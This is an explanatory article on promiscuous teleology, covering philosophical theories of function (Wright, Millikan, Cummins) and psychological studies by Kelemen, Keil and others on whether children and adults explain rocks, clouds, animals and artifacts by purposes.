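# Promiscuous teleology: why children and adults explain things by purposes they may not have

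## What is an explanation by purpose, and when is it correct?

Promiscuous teleology is the tendency to explain all kinds of things, including rocks, clouds and rivers, by what they are for. The developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen proposed the idea in 1999 after finding that young children would name a purpose for almost anything. "Teleology" comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. The tendency is "promiscuous" because it is unrestrained, so a child who knows that clocks are for telling the time will also say that clouds are for raining. Psychologists have since looked for the same habit in adults, and they disagree about how far it extends, where it comes from and whether people outgrow it. Their research depends on the older philosophical question of when naming a purpose is the right way to explain something.

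An explanation by purpose says what something is for. For example, a pen has ink in it so that people can write, and birds have wings so that they can fly. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, describe an experiment in which Kelemen asked children a question like "Why is this rock pointy?" and offered them two answers: little bits of stuff piled up on the rock, or being pointy keeps animals from sitting on it. The children tended to choose the answer about the animals.

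That answer has the same grammar as the answers about pens and birds, but it is wrong. A manufacturer put ink in the pen because ink makes writing possible. Birds have wings today partly because, in their ancestors, wings that were better for flying led to more offspring. The rock did not get its shape in either of these ways. Animals may well avoid sitting on it, but it would have the same shape if no animal had ever lived.

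A *teleological explanation* accounts for a thing or event by its purpose, function or goal. A *mechanistic explanation* cites the earlier causes or physical processes that produced it. Often both are true. Birds, for example, have wings because wings let them fly, and also because certain genes switch on in the embryo and make a limb grow in a certain way. A pointy rock has only a mechanistic explanation. "It is pointy so that animals won't sit on it" is an *unwarranted* teleological explanation, meaning that the purpose it names played no part in producing the thing.

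### Explaining the present by the future

Aristotle thought that every "why" question had an answer of this kind. One of his four kinds of cause, the final cause, was "that for the sake of which" a thing exists or happens. Lombrozo and Carey give some of his examples: a man walks about for the sake of his health, plants have leaves in order to shade their fruit, and rocks fall in order to reach their natural place. Most educated people today would accept the first explanation, correct the purpose given in the second, and reject the third.

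Even the walker's case is puzzling, because his health comes after the walk, and causes are supposed to come before their effects. In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher Justin Garson raises the same puzzle about a kidney. A kidney must be in the body before it can filter blood, so how can its filtering explain why it is there? Philosophers call this the problem of backwards causation.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim pointed out in 1948 that when we explain a person's action by its goal, the goal is shorthand for an intention. The man's wish for health and his belief that walking will help both come before the walk, so his future health doesn't have to cause it. A pen can be explained by its purpose in the same way, because its manufacturer intended it for writing before making it.

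Kidneys have no manufacturer, and for a long time philosophers saw two ways to deal with their apparent purpose. Thomas Aquinas held that natural things do have purposes and that a mind must therefore direct them, as an archer directs an arrow. He used this to argue for the existence of God. Immanuel Kant, on one reading that Garson sets out, agreed that a real purpose requires a mind but denied that natural science could appeal to such a mind. Biologists could still study organisms *as if* someone had made them for a purpose, because doing so suggests good hypotheses, as long as they did not treat that assumption as a finding.

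The philosopher Daniel Dennett later gave an account of "as if" thinking that psychologists often use. He distinguished three stances a person can take toward an object to predict what it will do. For example, someone taking the *physical stance* toward an old thermostat reasons that the metal strip inside will bend as it cools and close a circuit. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the strip and reasons that thermostats switch on the heating when a room gets cold, so this one will too. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thermostat as an agent that believes the room is cold, wants it warmer and acts accordingly. The intentional stance is unnecessary for a thermostat, but it is often the only method that works for people and dogs. Kelemen proposes, roughly, that children attribute purposes to rocks and clouds because they apply the intentional stance well beyond the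 agents it suits.

A stance is a method of prediction, and a successful prediction does not show how the thing came to exist. Somebody could predict a river's behavior quite well by supposing that it wants to reach the sea. Finding out whether the river flows *in order to* reach the sea requires a test based on causes.

### Wright's condition

The philosopher Larry Wright supplied one in 1973 and developed it in his book *Teleological Explanations* (1976). The function of X is Z, he wrote, when two things hold:

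- Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there;
- X is there because it does Z.

Part of the appeal of Wright's definition of function was its brevity. Godfrey-Smith remarks that philosophers of the 1960s had grown used to definitions with at least six lines and four variables. Wright's requirement that Z be a consequence of X is easy to meet, since everything has many consequences. The more restrictive requirement is that X be there because it does Z. A heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump, so pumping is their function and thumping is a side effect.

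For the "because" to be true, the process that produced X must have been sensitive to what X does. Wright called such a causal history a *consequence etiology*. Examples include a person building something for a result they foresee, natural selection, and learning by reward, in which an animal repeats an action because of its earlier results. Wright, unlike Aquinas and Kant, could therefore say that an organ can literally have a purpose without a mind behind it.

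The pen passes the test. Ink lets it write, and someone put the ink there because they saw that it would. An eye passes too. Eyes let animals see, and over many generations animals that saw a little better left more young, so eyes spread and improved because of the sight they provided.

In *Candide*, Voltaire made fun of explaining things this way by having Dr Pangloss teach that noses exist to carry spectacles. Holding up glasses is a consequence of having a nose, but it can't be why noses exist, because people had noses long before they had glasses. The bridge of a pair of glasses, however, is shaped the way it is because that shape sits well on a nose.

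Rain makes plants grow, but this benefit doesn't explain why rain falls. Rain falls because water vapour cools and condenses, and it falls the same way on the open ocean and on bare rock.

The sentence "worms burrow in order to aerate the soil" is harder to judge. Burrowing does let air into the soil, but the usual explanation is that earthworms burrow because it brings them food, moisture and shelter. On that explanation, the sentence fails Wright's condition just as the rain sentence does. But if biologists found that looser soil had helped the worms that loosened it to survive and breed, and that the habit had spread partly for that reason, the sentence would be true, or partly true. Only biological evidence can settle which is the case.

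A person who gives an unwarranted explanation may therefore be reasoning well from a mistaken belief about causes. Someone who believes that God sends the rain for the sake of the crops believes that the rain has a consequence etiology, and if that belief were true, the explanation would be warranted. Lombrozo and Carey make a similar point about Aristotle, whose physics attributed goals to falling rocks. Wright meant his condition as an account of when such explanations are legitimate. Lombrozo and Carey ask whether ordinary people's judgments follow it and find that they do in part, as discussed later.

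### Leaks, hearts and broken can openers

Wright's definition counts some effects as functions when they are not. Garson recounts two cases that the philosopher Christopher Boorse brought against it in 1976. In the first, a laboratory hose springs a leak and gives off a noxious gas, which knocks out every scientist who comes to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a result of the leak. This meets both halves of the definition, but it would be bizarre to say that the leak's function is to knock people out. In the second, obesity can make a person sedentary, which helps to keep the person obese, but it does not follow that obesity is *for* sitting down. Another philosopher, Mark Bedau, gave the example of a stick that floats down a stream, brushes against a rock and stays there because of the backwash it creates.

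The most popular reply is that a function requires natural selection as well as a loop. Boorse's leak keeps itself going by knocking out scientists, but it was never selected over rival leaks for doing so. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defines a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. On this *selected-effects* view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped well were selected over hearts that pumped badly. Garson judges some version of this view to be probably the most widely held theory of function among philosophers.

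This definition faces two objections. First, William Harvey correctly announced in 1628 that the function of the heart is to move the blood in a circle. That was more than two centuries before Darwin published anything on natural selection, so Harvey can hardly have meant that selection had favoured hearts for doing so. Neander replies that the definition describes what modern biologists mean by "function", which need not be what Harvey meant. Second, some cave fish have rudimentary eyes. Selection once favoured those eyes for seeing, but nobody wants to say that the remnants are still for sight. Several philosophers therefore count only fairly recent selection.

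Artifacts are an even harder case. The first can opener was for opening cans as soon as it was made, though it had no ancestors. One can argue that its inventor carried out a kind of selection mentally, by imagining shapes and discarding the bad ones. Or one can accept, as Godfrey-Smith does, that artifacts and organs have functions in somewhat different senses. The second view seems less strained. It also fits the psychology, because a child who thinks that someone made a mountain is making a different mistake from one who thinks that the mountain grew its peak for a reason.

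Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, covers both kinds with a two-part definition. Roughly, a thing has a *proper function* F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. A heart gets its function this way. A thing can also have F as its function if something whose own function is to get F done produced it as a means to that end. For example, a can opener that works on a wholly new principle gets its function from its inventor's purpose, and on Millikan's theory that purpose has a history of its own.

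Millikan's definition makes a thing's function depend entirely on its history, and she accepts a strange result. If scattered molecules came together by accident and formed an exact double of you, the thing in its chest would pump blood exactly as your heart does. But by her definition, pumping would not be its function, because it is not a copy of anything. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that she is saying what functions actually are, as a chemist does in saying that water is H₂O, rather than describing how people use the word. On her view, an imaginary case that merely looks like the real thing is no more a counterexample to her definition than fool's gold is to the chemistry of gold.

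Millikan also denies that she and Wright hold the same view, though writers often group them together. When Wright wrote that an organ is there because it does Z, he denied that this meant "because things like it did Z in the past". Millikan objects that he never explains how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present. Her objection seems right, and Wright's definition works best if it includes the history, as it does for Lombrozo and Carey, who describe a historical process behind the feature.

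Robert Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, leaves history out of his account of function altogether. In his view, naming a thing's function explains why the thing is there only if it is an artifact, though he thought philosophers had assumed that this was the point of naming any function. For example, a sundial has an upright pointer to cast a shadow that shows the time. This explains why the pointer is there because it gives the reason of whoever put it there. But the pointer could instead be a fragment of stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, and that local people have used to tell the time for centuries. Cummins says that showing the time is now the stone's function, but that this does not explain how it got there. Likewise, a hollow in a boulder may have the function of holding holy water even though a glacier carved it.

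According to Cummins, functions explain how a larger system manages to do something. A part has the function of doing F in a system if it can do F there and its doing F is part of a correct analysis of some ability of the whole system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body moves food, oxygen and waste around. But one could also analyse the body's ability to make circulatory noises, and the heart's thumping would be part of that analysis. Cummins replies that this second analysis has little value, because there is little to explain about how smaller noises make up a larger one. He concedes that the two analyses differ only in degree.

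Cummins also objects to the biological half of Wright's view. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small pouch that pumps out excess water. Some marine species have one too, although their problem is too little water. Cummins argues that an organism has the pouch because its genes specify one, and that what the pouch does cannot alter those genes. Selection can only remove some of the genetic plans that mutation has produced.

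All of this is true, but it doesn't answer the ordinary question. The answer to "Why does this sparrow have wings?" may well be that it inherited genes for wings. "Why do birds have wings?" is usually a question about the population, and trimming explains why a population contains one sort of creature and lacks another. Cummins allows that selection can explain why the sort of organism with the pouch exists. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology* (1993), the philosopher Ron McClamrock argues along these lines that Cummins misdescribes how evolutionary explanations use functions.

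Millikan objects instead that Cummins has described something other than purpose. Clouds contribute to the water cycle by producing rain, so by Cummins's definition that is arguably their function. Yet clouds have no purpose. One sign of this is that a cloud that produces no rain has not failed, whereas a can opener that will not open cans is a bad can opener, and a diseased heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump. Cummins ties function to what a thing is able to do, so he has trouble saying what the diseased heart is failing at.

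English blurs the distinction that Millikan wants. In *Further Notes on Functions*, Grim (1977) describes his stuffed moose head, which functions as a hat rack, and points out that holding hats is the function of the hat rack and not of the moose. *Teleological Functions* (2021), a post on a philosophy blog, defends another proposal, that functions are regular contributions to the goals of organisms. On this view, a thing's function need not depend on its history.

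For most of the cases that psychologists use, it makes little difference which historical theory one prefers. Wright, Neander and Millikan all deny, for example, that a pointy rock is for keeping animals off. The choice between Cummins and the historical theories matters more, because a child who says that clouds are "for raining" may think that clouds exist in order to rain, or she may only be reporting what clouds do, in which case she is right.

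### Scope, source and persistence

"Promiscuous teleology" covers three claims, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

One claim, about scope, is that children at first attribute purposes to things of all kinds. The rival view, selective teleology, is that even young children mostly attribute purposes only to artifacts and the parts of living things. To decide between these views, researchers have to ask children about rocks and clouds as well as clocks and noses, let them answer that a thing isn't for anything, and find out what they mean by "for".

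Kelemen also makes a claim about the *source* of the habit. She holds that it grows out of the way children understand intentional action, so that they come to see purposes in rocks by extending their understanding of people's purposes. She could be wrong about this even if she is right about scope. Children live among artifacts, and adults often tell them what things are for, so they might simply overextend what they learn about objects such as spoons. Lombrozo and Carey cite Kelemen's finding that the things for which children accept a purpose tend to be the things for which they also name a creator, usually a person or God, as her account predicts. But this correlation doesn't show which belief came first. A child who already believes that rain has a purpose might then look for someone who intended it.

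The last claim, *persistence*, is that the tendency survives into adulthood beneath whatever people learn later. The early theory did not include it. As Lombrozo and Carey summarise Kelemen's early work, children begin by overextending purposes and restrict them with age and education, and the adults in her studies did restrict them. Evidence for persistence has to come from adults, preferably ones who know the correct explanation but still give one by purpose. An adult who agrees that rain falls so that plants can grow may have kept a habit from childhood, but he may also have picked up the idea later, perhaps in church, or never have learned why rain falls.

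## Do children think that rocks, clouds and tigers are for something?

The claim about scope is the easiest to test, because the rival views predict different answers to simple questions. The psychologist Frank Keil, who defends selective teleology, came to this view while arguing about whether young children understand biology at all. Other psychologists held that, until about school age, children can only think about animals as if they were people. Keil replied that children understand living things in their own right from early on, and that the core of this understanding is a sense of what body parts are for. On his view, a four-year-old already knows that feet serve a purpose and stones do not.

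Kelemen (1999), in *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, describes two accounts of why people see purposes in things. The anthropologist Scott Atran thinks people are born with a mental mechanism for sorting living things, that this mechanism leads them to look for purposes, and that they understand chairs by comparing them to bodies. Keil thinks the readiness to see purposes is more general, and that things with distinct parts, such as clocks and hands, trigger it.

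Both sides expect children and adults to say that a clock, a clock's hand and a tiger's paw are for something, and both expect adults to deny that mountains are for anything. They disagree about whether children will also name a purpose for mountains, clouds and whole tigers, as Kelemen predicts, or will answer much as adults do, as Keil predicts.

### Green plants and green emeralds

In 1992 Keil asked kindergartners and second graders why a plant or an emerald was green. They could choose a purpose ("it helps there be more of them") or a physical cause ("tiny parts mix together to give them a green color"). The second graders preferred the purpose for plants and the cause for emeralds, as Keil had predicted. The kindergartners had no clear preference.

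Kelemen gives two reasons for doubting that Keil's result supports selective teleology. First, if a sense of purpose separates living things from stones early in life, the kindergartners should have shown it too. (They did lean the same way, and the answers may have been too abstract for them.) Second, the wording made Keil's prediction likely to come true. People say that something helps a plant or is better for it, but they rarely say this about an emerald, or even about a chair, which they are sure has a purpose. A second grader could therefore have picked "helps there be more" for the plant because it sounded like talk about plants.

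### Asking what a mountain is for

Kelemen tried a more direct question with 16 four- and five-year-olds. She introduced them to King Puppet, who wasn't very smart and sometimes asked silly questions that had no answer. The children practised on questions such as "where do you switch the dog on?" and learned to tell him when a question was silly or when they didn't know. The puppet then showed them 22 photographs and asked what each thing, and a part of it, was for. Sixteen undergraduates went through the same routine.

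The children named a purpose in 68% of their answers and the adults in 55%. The gap was modest and only marginally significant, because both groups readily named purposes for clocks, pockets and ears. The difference came from the remaining items. Children told the puppet that mountains were "to climb", that clouds were "for rain" and that lions were "for walking". They said a man was for walking around, for making money or "for being happy for somebody".

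The adults assigned purposes more freely than either theory predicts. They gave a purpose in 38% of their answers about the mountain and the cloud, the only nonliving natural things in the set. They also named purposes about as often as the children did for pets and farm animals, for baby animals, and for plants, which the adults tended to describe as producers of oxygen.

The children could decline to name a purpose. Most said "I don't know" at least once, usually about an unfamiliar machine, though only five ever called a question silly. The purposes they did name are harder to interpret, since a child who says that a mountain is "to climb" may only be reporting what people do with it.

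To find out, Kelemen asked 24 other children of the same age, and 24 undergraduates, to settle an argument between two friends, Ben and Jane. She first showed them the point of a pencil, which is made for writing, and a pile of pencil shavings, which somebody might use for something but which isn't made for anything. Then she showed them pictures and told them what each friend thought. Ben might say that a tiger is made for something, perhaps for walking and being seen at the zoo, and that this is why it is here. Jane would answer that these are just things it can do. The participants pointed to the friend they thought was right. Ben's position comes close to Wright's condition, since it gives the purpose as the reason the tiger exists.

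The children chose "made for something" on 73% of trials about clouds and icebergs, and the adults on 33%. The children chose it on 83% of trials about artifacts, such as jeans and a ring, which is not reliably higher than their 73%. For a lump on a mountainside, 83% of the children and 12% of the adults chose a purpose. The two groups answered similarly about whole living things, with the adults choosing a purpose on 69% of trials and the children on 77%. Kelemen suspects that some adults took Jane's view as a denial that life has value, or were thinking of their religion.

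This is better evidence than the answers to King Puppet, but the children judged the shavings only in practice, where the experimenter corrected them. In the test, they never had to judge anything that everyone agrees has no purpose. A child who prefers a positive claim to "this is silly" would have chosen "made for something" for both jeans and icebergs. A misunderstanding of the word "for" is a less likely explanation, since a third experiment, on invented gadgets and animals, found that children use the word much as adults do.

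### Pointy rocks

In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?*, Kelemen (1999) tested older children and no longer asked what things were "for". Her participants were 16 children each from first, second and fourth grade (about seven, eight and ten years old) and 16 undergraduates. Everyone saw pictures of four prehistoric animals, each with something nonliving from its habitat: pointy rocks, a still pond, grainy sand or green stones. Kelemen asked why the animal had a certain feature and why, for example, the rocks were so pointy. Each time, she offered two answers and asked which made more sense. She worded every purpose with the neutral phrase "so that" to avoid the problem with Keil's wording.

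Half of the purposes were *self-serving*, meaning that they benefited the thing itself, such as rocks being pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them and break them. The other half were *social*, meaning that they benefited somebody else, such as rocks being pointy so that itchy animals could scratch on them. Adults treat the two differently when they think about bodies. They mostly agreed that Cryptoclidus, a swimming reptile, had a long neck so that it could grab fish, but not so that it could hold up friends who were tired from swimming.

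The table gives the share of trials on which each group chose a purpose for the nonliving things. Its last column comes from a second study, which began with a lesson about clouds.

| Group | Self-serving purposes | Social purposes | All purposes | All purposes, after the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graders | 78% | 63% | 71% | 68% |
| Second graders | 72% | 78% | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth graders | 44% | 69% | 57% | 44% |
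| Adults | 13% | 9% | 11% | 11% |

The younger children differed greatly from the adults, and the kind of purpose children preferred changed with age. First graders leaned toward explanations in which rocks protect themselves, second graders accepted either kind, and fourth graders preferred explanations in which rocks are useful to others. Kelemen suggests that these ten-year-olds had stopped treating rocks as if they were alive, and may have picked up the popular idea that everything in nature supports everything else.

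The fourth graders' overall score of 57% is not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Kelemen reports that 12 of the 16 chose a purpose on at least two of their four trials, but about 11 would have done so by guessing. Counting the children who chose a purpose three or four times is more informative. Guessing would produce about five in each group, and there were 11 among the first graders, 12 among the second graders and seven among the fourth graders.

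It is odd on either theory that the first graders chose a purpose for the animals' body parts on only 53% of trials, less often than for the rocks. Kelemen treats this as an anomaly, because the first graders in her second study chose purposes for the same body parts much more often. The children's choices may also have depended on how good both of the answers they were offered were. The physical answer about the rocks was that little bits of stuff had piled up over a long time, which is a poor account of how a rock gets a point. Children were free to offer an answer of their own, but a seven-year-old who has never learned about rocks may not have one, and would then be left with the purpose if the physical answer didn't convince her.

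She might also think that the experiment is a storytelling game. Kelemen therefore repeated it with 64 new participants and first explained, with pictures, how clouds form. She told them that the sun warms the water in a lake or an ocean, that some of it turns into bubbles too small to see, that these float up, cool and turn back into drops, and that a great many drops together make a cloud. Then she asked the participants to think like a scientist and went on to the animals and rocks.

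The first and second graders still chose purposes about 70% of the time, so they probably hadn't taken the questions for make-believe. The fourth graders chose purposes on 44% of trials, which is no different from guessing. Kelemen says that only the fourth graders shifted. But different children took part in the two studies, and when she compared the studies directly, she found no statistically significant effect of the lesson, either overall or in one grade more than another. It is safer to conclude that ten-year-olds are less drawn to purposes than seven- and eight-year-olds, with or without a lesson, since that difference was reliable when she combined the two studies.

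### Does a dry cloud need fixing?

Even if the children were serious, they may fall back on purposes only when somebody asks for an explanation, and otherwise not think of a rock as being for anything. Or they may believe that natural things really have purposes. In that case, Kelemen points out, a river too dirty for animals to drink from would seem broken to them, as a refrigerator does when it stops cooling. Millikan took the possibility of this kind of failure as a sign of a real purpose.

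DiYanni and Kelemen (2005), in *Time to get a new mountain?*, tested whether children see such failures in nature. They questioned 15 children aged five and six, 17 aged seven to nine, and 16 college graduates. A typical question was whether you would need to fix or replace a cloud that could no longer make rain. Others were about a mountain that nobody could climb, wind that could not blow, a lion that could not run around, and a vacuum cleaner that no longer sucked up dirt.

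Nearly everyone, at every age, wanted to fix or replace the artifacts. When asked about the mountain, the wind and the cloud, 67% of the younger children said yes to at least two of the three. The older children were divided, with 29% saying yes to all three and 29% to none. The adults were not asked about the cloud, and 81% of them said no to both the mountain and the wind. About half of the children in each age group said yes to every question about a living thing.

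DiYanni and Kelemen consider the objection that a child might say a dry cloud needs fixing just because it has stopped doing what clouds usually do, whether or not she thinks clouds are for raining. They reply that the same children mostly said that an unplugged television, a moon hidden behind a cloud and a sleepy bird didn't need fixing, though these had also stopped doing what they usually do. They add that children were most likely to say that artifacts needed fixing, which would be strange if "needs fixing" only meant "is not behaving normally".

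The reply about the television and the bird is weak, because neither has lost an ability, as the cloud had. The television only needs plugging in, and the bird will wake up by itself. A lion that can no longer run probably does need a vet, even if lions are not for running. The results for mountains and wind are more interesting, because it is odd to want either repaired. They suggest that five-year-olds have some idea of purpose even when no adult is asking them for an explanation.

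### What children ask

Kelemen, alone or with a collaborator, ran all of these experiments after Keil's, and in most of them an adult brought up the purpose. The strongest evidence for selective teleology comes from studies that leave it to children to bring up purpose.

In *What Do Children Want To Know About Animals And Artifacts?*, Greif, Kemler Nelson and colleagues (2006) showed 32 preschoolers unfamiliar artifacts and animals and invited them to ask questions. The children asked "What is it?" about both. They also asked what the artifacts were for, but never asked this about an animal. With animals, they were more likely to ask what kind they were, what they ate and where they lived.

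Children who ask "What is it?" could be asking what the thing is for. In an earlier experiment, Kemler Nelson, Egan and Holt (2004), in *When Children Ask, "What Is It?"*, answered that question about artifacts with either the object's name or its function. Children who heard the name tended to go on asking, while children who heard the function seemed satisfied. Children might also want to know a purpose when they ask "What is it?" about an animal, but the questions about food and homes make this unlikely.

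Preschoolers had made a similar distinction for King Puppet. They gave a purpose for 87% of the parts of living things but only 56% of whole living things, and Kelemen accepts that this fits selective teleology. The distinction disappeared when Ben and Jane did the arguing, perhaps because children will agree to a purpose for a tiger that they would not have thought of themselves. On balance, the selective view fits the evidence on tigers well. But Greif and colleagues did not show the children any rocks or clouds, which are where the two theories differ most.

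In *Why Things Happen*, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) studied the questions children asked at home on any subject. Mothers in 48 families of Mexican descent in California reported what their three- to five-year-olds had asked over about two weeks. Of the 431 questions that called for an explanation, only seven could only be requests for a purpose, such as "What are there stars for?" Most of the rest were "why" questions, such as "Why does it rain?", which can be requests for a cause or a purpose.

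Seven in 431 is weak evidence against the idea that children think rain has a purpose, because at home the children rarely asked "what for" about artifacts either, and nobody doubts that they think artifacts have purposes. The children in the other study were looking at objects they had never seen before, which presumably gave them more reason to ask. Quechua speakers can mark a purpose with a word ending, and Gelman (2015) found that five-year-olds and their parents used this ending most for artifacts, food and animals.

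Children don't seem to be simply repeating what adults tell them, either. When the Californian parents answered ambiguous questions about things like rain and nightfall, they gave causes more than twice as often as purposes. Only 9 of the 21 parents who faced such a question ever gave a purpose, and some had practical motives, as in the explanation that it gets dark because we have to go to sleep.

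### Learning about the planet Bizorm

If children find explanations by purpose the most natural, they should learn new ones more easily than new mechanistic explanations. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018), in *Young children’s learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, tested this with 60 preschoolers, most of them four or five years old, using a picture book about a planet called Bizorm. One group heard purposes, for example that caves on Bizorm are very dark so that animals can hide in them. Another heard mechanisms, for example that the caves are dark because they have no holes for light to shine through. A third heard only "Wow, look at this!" All the children then explained five similar pictures from Bizorm and five new things on Earth, including a hot desert and loud thunder.

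Both kinds of explanation were about equally easy to learn. On the Bizorm pictures, the group that had heard purposes gave purposes for 3.2 of the five items, and the group that had heard mechanisms gave mechanisms for 3.0. These were gains of 2.9 and 2.3 over the untrained group, a difference that could easily be chance. With the new things on Earth, hearing purposes raised the number of purposes given from 0.35 to 1.05, and hearing mechanisms raised the number of mechanisms from 2.4 to 3.4. The rise in purposes is too small to be reliable by itself, though the two rises did not differ significantly.

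With 20 children in each group, the study could have missed a modest advantage for one kind of explanation. Lombrozo and colleagues also warn that even a very weak bias might grow into a strong preference as children get older or as a culture passes on its explanations.

The untrained children's answers are more of a problem for Kelemen. When the experimenter asked them why the desert was so hot or the thunder so loud, without offering answers, they gave a mechanism for an average of 2.4 of the five items and a purpose for only 0.35. Some of these mechanisms were rough. One child's answer that a canyon was deep "because you dug it so deep" counted as mechanistic, although it mentions a digger. On the Bizorm pictures, the untrained children gave an average of 0.7 mechanisms and 0.3 purposes, so about four answers in five were neither. Many simply repeated the fact or described the picture,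 as in "'Cause that's how caves are." When these children had no cause to give, they usually gave no real explanation, whereas promiscuous teleology would lead us to expect them to give a purpose.

After each free answer, the children chose between a purpose and a mechanism, and they split about evenly. Lombrozo and colleagues set these forced choices aside because children sometimes take a second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong, and these children switched from one kind of explanation to the other about a quarter of the time. The even split therefore may not count against what Kelemen found with rocks.

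A more recent experiment went further against Kelemen. In *Core knowledge influences explanatory reasoning in children and infants*, Berson and Feigenson (2025) showed 26 preschoolers natural events, ordinary physical events and surprising physical events, and had them choose between a purpose and a mechanism as the explanation. The children strongly preferred mechanisms, which Berson and Feigenson attribute to children's early knowledge of how objects behave. The paper reports one overall preference for the three kinds of event combined, so the physical events may have produced most of it. If so, the result would not much surprise Kelemen, who thinks that children use purposes where they don't yet know the causes.

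### Accepting a purpose and looking for one

Some of the disagreement may come from the word "why". Joo, Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Implicit questions shape information preferences*, point out that it can mean "how did this come about?" or "what is the purpose of this?" They asked 100 adults what a person asking various "why" questions really wanted to know. The answer was the purpose in 95% of responses about artifacts and 86% of those about animals. For rocks and other nonliving natural things, it was how they came about in 87% of responses. The kinds of explanation adults prefer follow the same pattern.

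A child who says that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch on them may therefore have understood the question differently. She may care more about what a pointy rock is good for than about how it got that way. If so, her choice is not a mistake about causes. Joo and colleagues tested only adults, so for children this remains a hypothesis. It also explains children's answers about rocks better than their answers about Ben and Jane. Ben and Jane agreed about what a cloud does but disagreed about whether that is why it exists, so a child interested only in uses had no reason to prefer Ben's view. Yet most of the children preferred the view that clouds and icebergs are made for something.

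This evidence contradicts strict selective teleology, the view that children from the start don't think rocks and clouds are for anything. In two studies, seven- and eight-year-olds chose purposes for nonliving things about 70% of the time, while adults did so 11% of the time. That gap is too large to be explained by small samples. Keil himself has since changed his position, suggesting that children may learn to limit purposes to artifacts and body parts. Kelemen notes that, if this is his view, they disagree about where the tendency to see purposes comes from, not about its scope.

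The evidence that purposes are a child's default is much weaker. Children readily accept purposes that an adult offers, but they seldom ask for them outright, and the preschoolers who explained deserts and thunder in their own words seldom mentioned any. Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) observe in *Understanding 'How'* that psychologists have for decades run parallel lines of research on explanation, one finding that people prefer purposes and the other that people seek out mechanisms. Age may account for part of the conflict, since the children who chose between explanations of pointy rocks were seven to ten and those who learned about Bizorm were mostly four or five. Lombrozo and colleagues did ask the same children first for an explanation and then for a choice, but most of those children had just heard sample explanations, and the second question may have made them doubt their first answers.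 A clearer test would ask untrained seven-year-olds to explain the pointy rocks in their own words and then to choose between explanations. It would also ask whether the rocks would still be pointy if there had never been any animals. A child who says yes can like the answer about scratching without believing that it explains how the rocks got their points.

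## How do children and adults decide what a made object is for?

A child who says that a cloud is for raining could mean several things by "for". Artifacts are better for studying what people mean by the word, because they really do have purposes. Suppose somebody makes a pot for brewing tea, and its next owner uses it only to water flowers. Someone who judges by the maker's intention will say the pot is for tea, while someone who judges by current use will say it is for watering flowers. Someone who judges by form will accept either purpose, along with anything else a pot with a spout can do.

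Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, asked whether a pot was a teapot or a watering can, and adults answered according to what its maker had intended. Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, review similar results, including a study in which the psychologist Lance Rips described an object that looked like an umbrella but that its creator had intended as a lampshade. Adults judged it to be a lampshade.

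Adults also consider an object's form. Malt and Johnson described to adults something that a company made and sold to carry people over water, which is what boats are for. It was a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins, and the adults said it wasn't a boat. Kelemen and Carey reply that people treat form as evidence of intention, and that these adults probably didn't believe anyone would design a boat like that. This is plausible, but it makes their view harder to test, because whenever people judge an object by its form rather than its stated purpose, Kelemen and Carey could say that people doubted the story.

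### Stretching clothes or exercising a back

In the third experiment of her 1999 preschool paper, Kelemen tested whether 32 four- and five-year-olds and 32 undergraduates would judge what an object is for by its maker's intention or by someone else's use of it. In one story, Ben makes an object for stretching clothes that his washer has shrunk and gives it to Jane as soon as he finishes it. Jane ends up exercising her bad back on it. Depending on the version, she trips and falls onto it once, keeps falling onto it, decides to lie on it once, or decides to lie on it every day. In every version, it helps her back. Participants said whether the object was for stretching clothes or for exercising a bad back.

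Half of the stories were about the body parts of invented animals. In one, all Proles use a certain part to tie themselves to rocks so that the wind won't blow them away, but one Prole uses hers to hang from a tree. The table combines both kinds of story and gives the share of answers that favoured the other use over the original one.

| The other use | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental, once | 16% | 10% |
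| Accidental, repeated | 20% | 8% |
| Deliberate, once | 27% | 17% |
| Deliberate, every day | 39% | 13% |

Both age groups reliably preferred the original purpose in all four versions. Kelemen found no significant difference between the versions, and concluded that preschoolers and adults have largely the same idea of function. But only eight children heard each version, and children chose the other use steadily more often as it became more deliberate and more regular, while adults did not. A larger study might well have found that a user's intentions matter more to children than to adults.

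Kelemen also included stories in which the only clues to an object's purpose were its appearance and its current use. One object looked made for scraping mud off shoes, but nobody had ever used it for that, and a character named Mary always used it to draw designs in cement. Children chose the actual use for 81% of these artifacts and adults for 96%. Kelemen wanted to check that people would choose a use at all, but the result also suggests that an object's form has little influence on what people think it is for when somebody regularly uses it for something else.

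### When the maker begins to matter

Matan and Carey found that children begin to rely on the maker's intention at a later age than Kelemen's results suggest. In one of their stories, a character makes an object to eat dinner on, but before anyone does, another character plays a throwing game with it in the park. Six-year-olds, like adults, called it a plate rather than a frisbee, and gave the maker's purpose as their reason. Four-year-olds were guessing in one experiment and did only slightly better in another. Many had trouble remembering who had made the object and why, perhaps because this hadn't seemed important to them.

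Even the four-year-olds who said "plate" may only have thought that whoever makes a thing has the right to name it. In 2002 Tamsin German and Susan Johnson asked about names and purposes separately. As Kelemen and Carey describe the study, five-year-olds preferred the maker's name for an object to a later owner's name, but they did not reliably favor the maker when asked what the object was "really for".

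German and Johnson suggest that the idea of design is hard for young children because they must understand that the maker intends a user to intend to do something with the object. Kelemen and Carey answer that a child need only think that the maker wants the object to do a job. They also point out that the adults in the study did poorly, since at first more than half of them chose the maker's purpose on no more than half of the trials. The stories may have been unconvincing, but adults may also follow the maker's purpose less strictly than psychologists had assumed.

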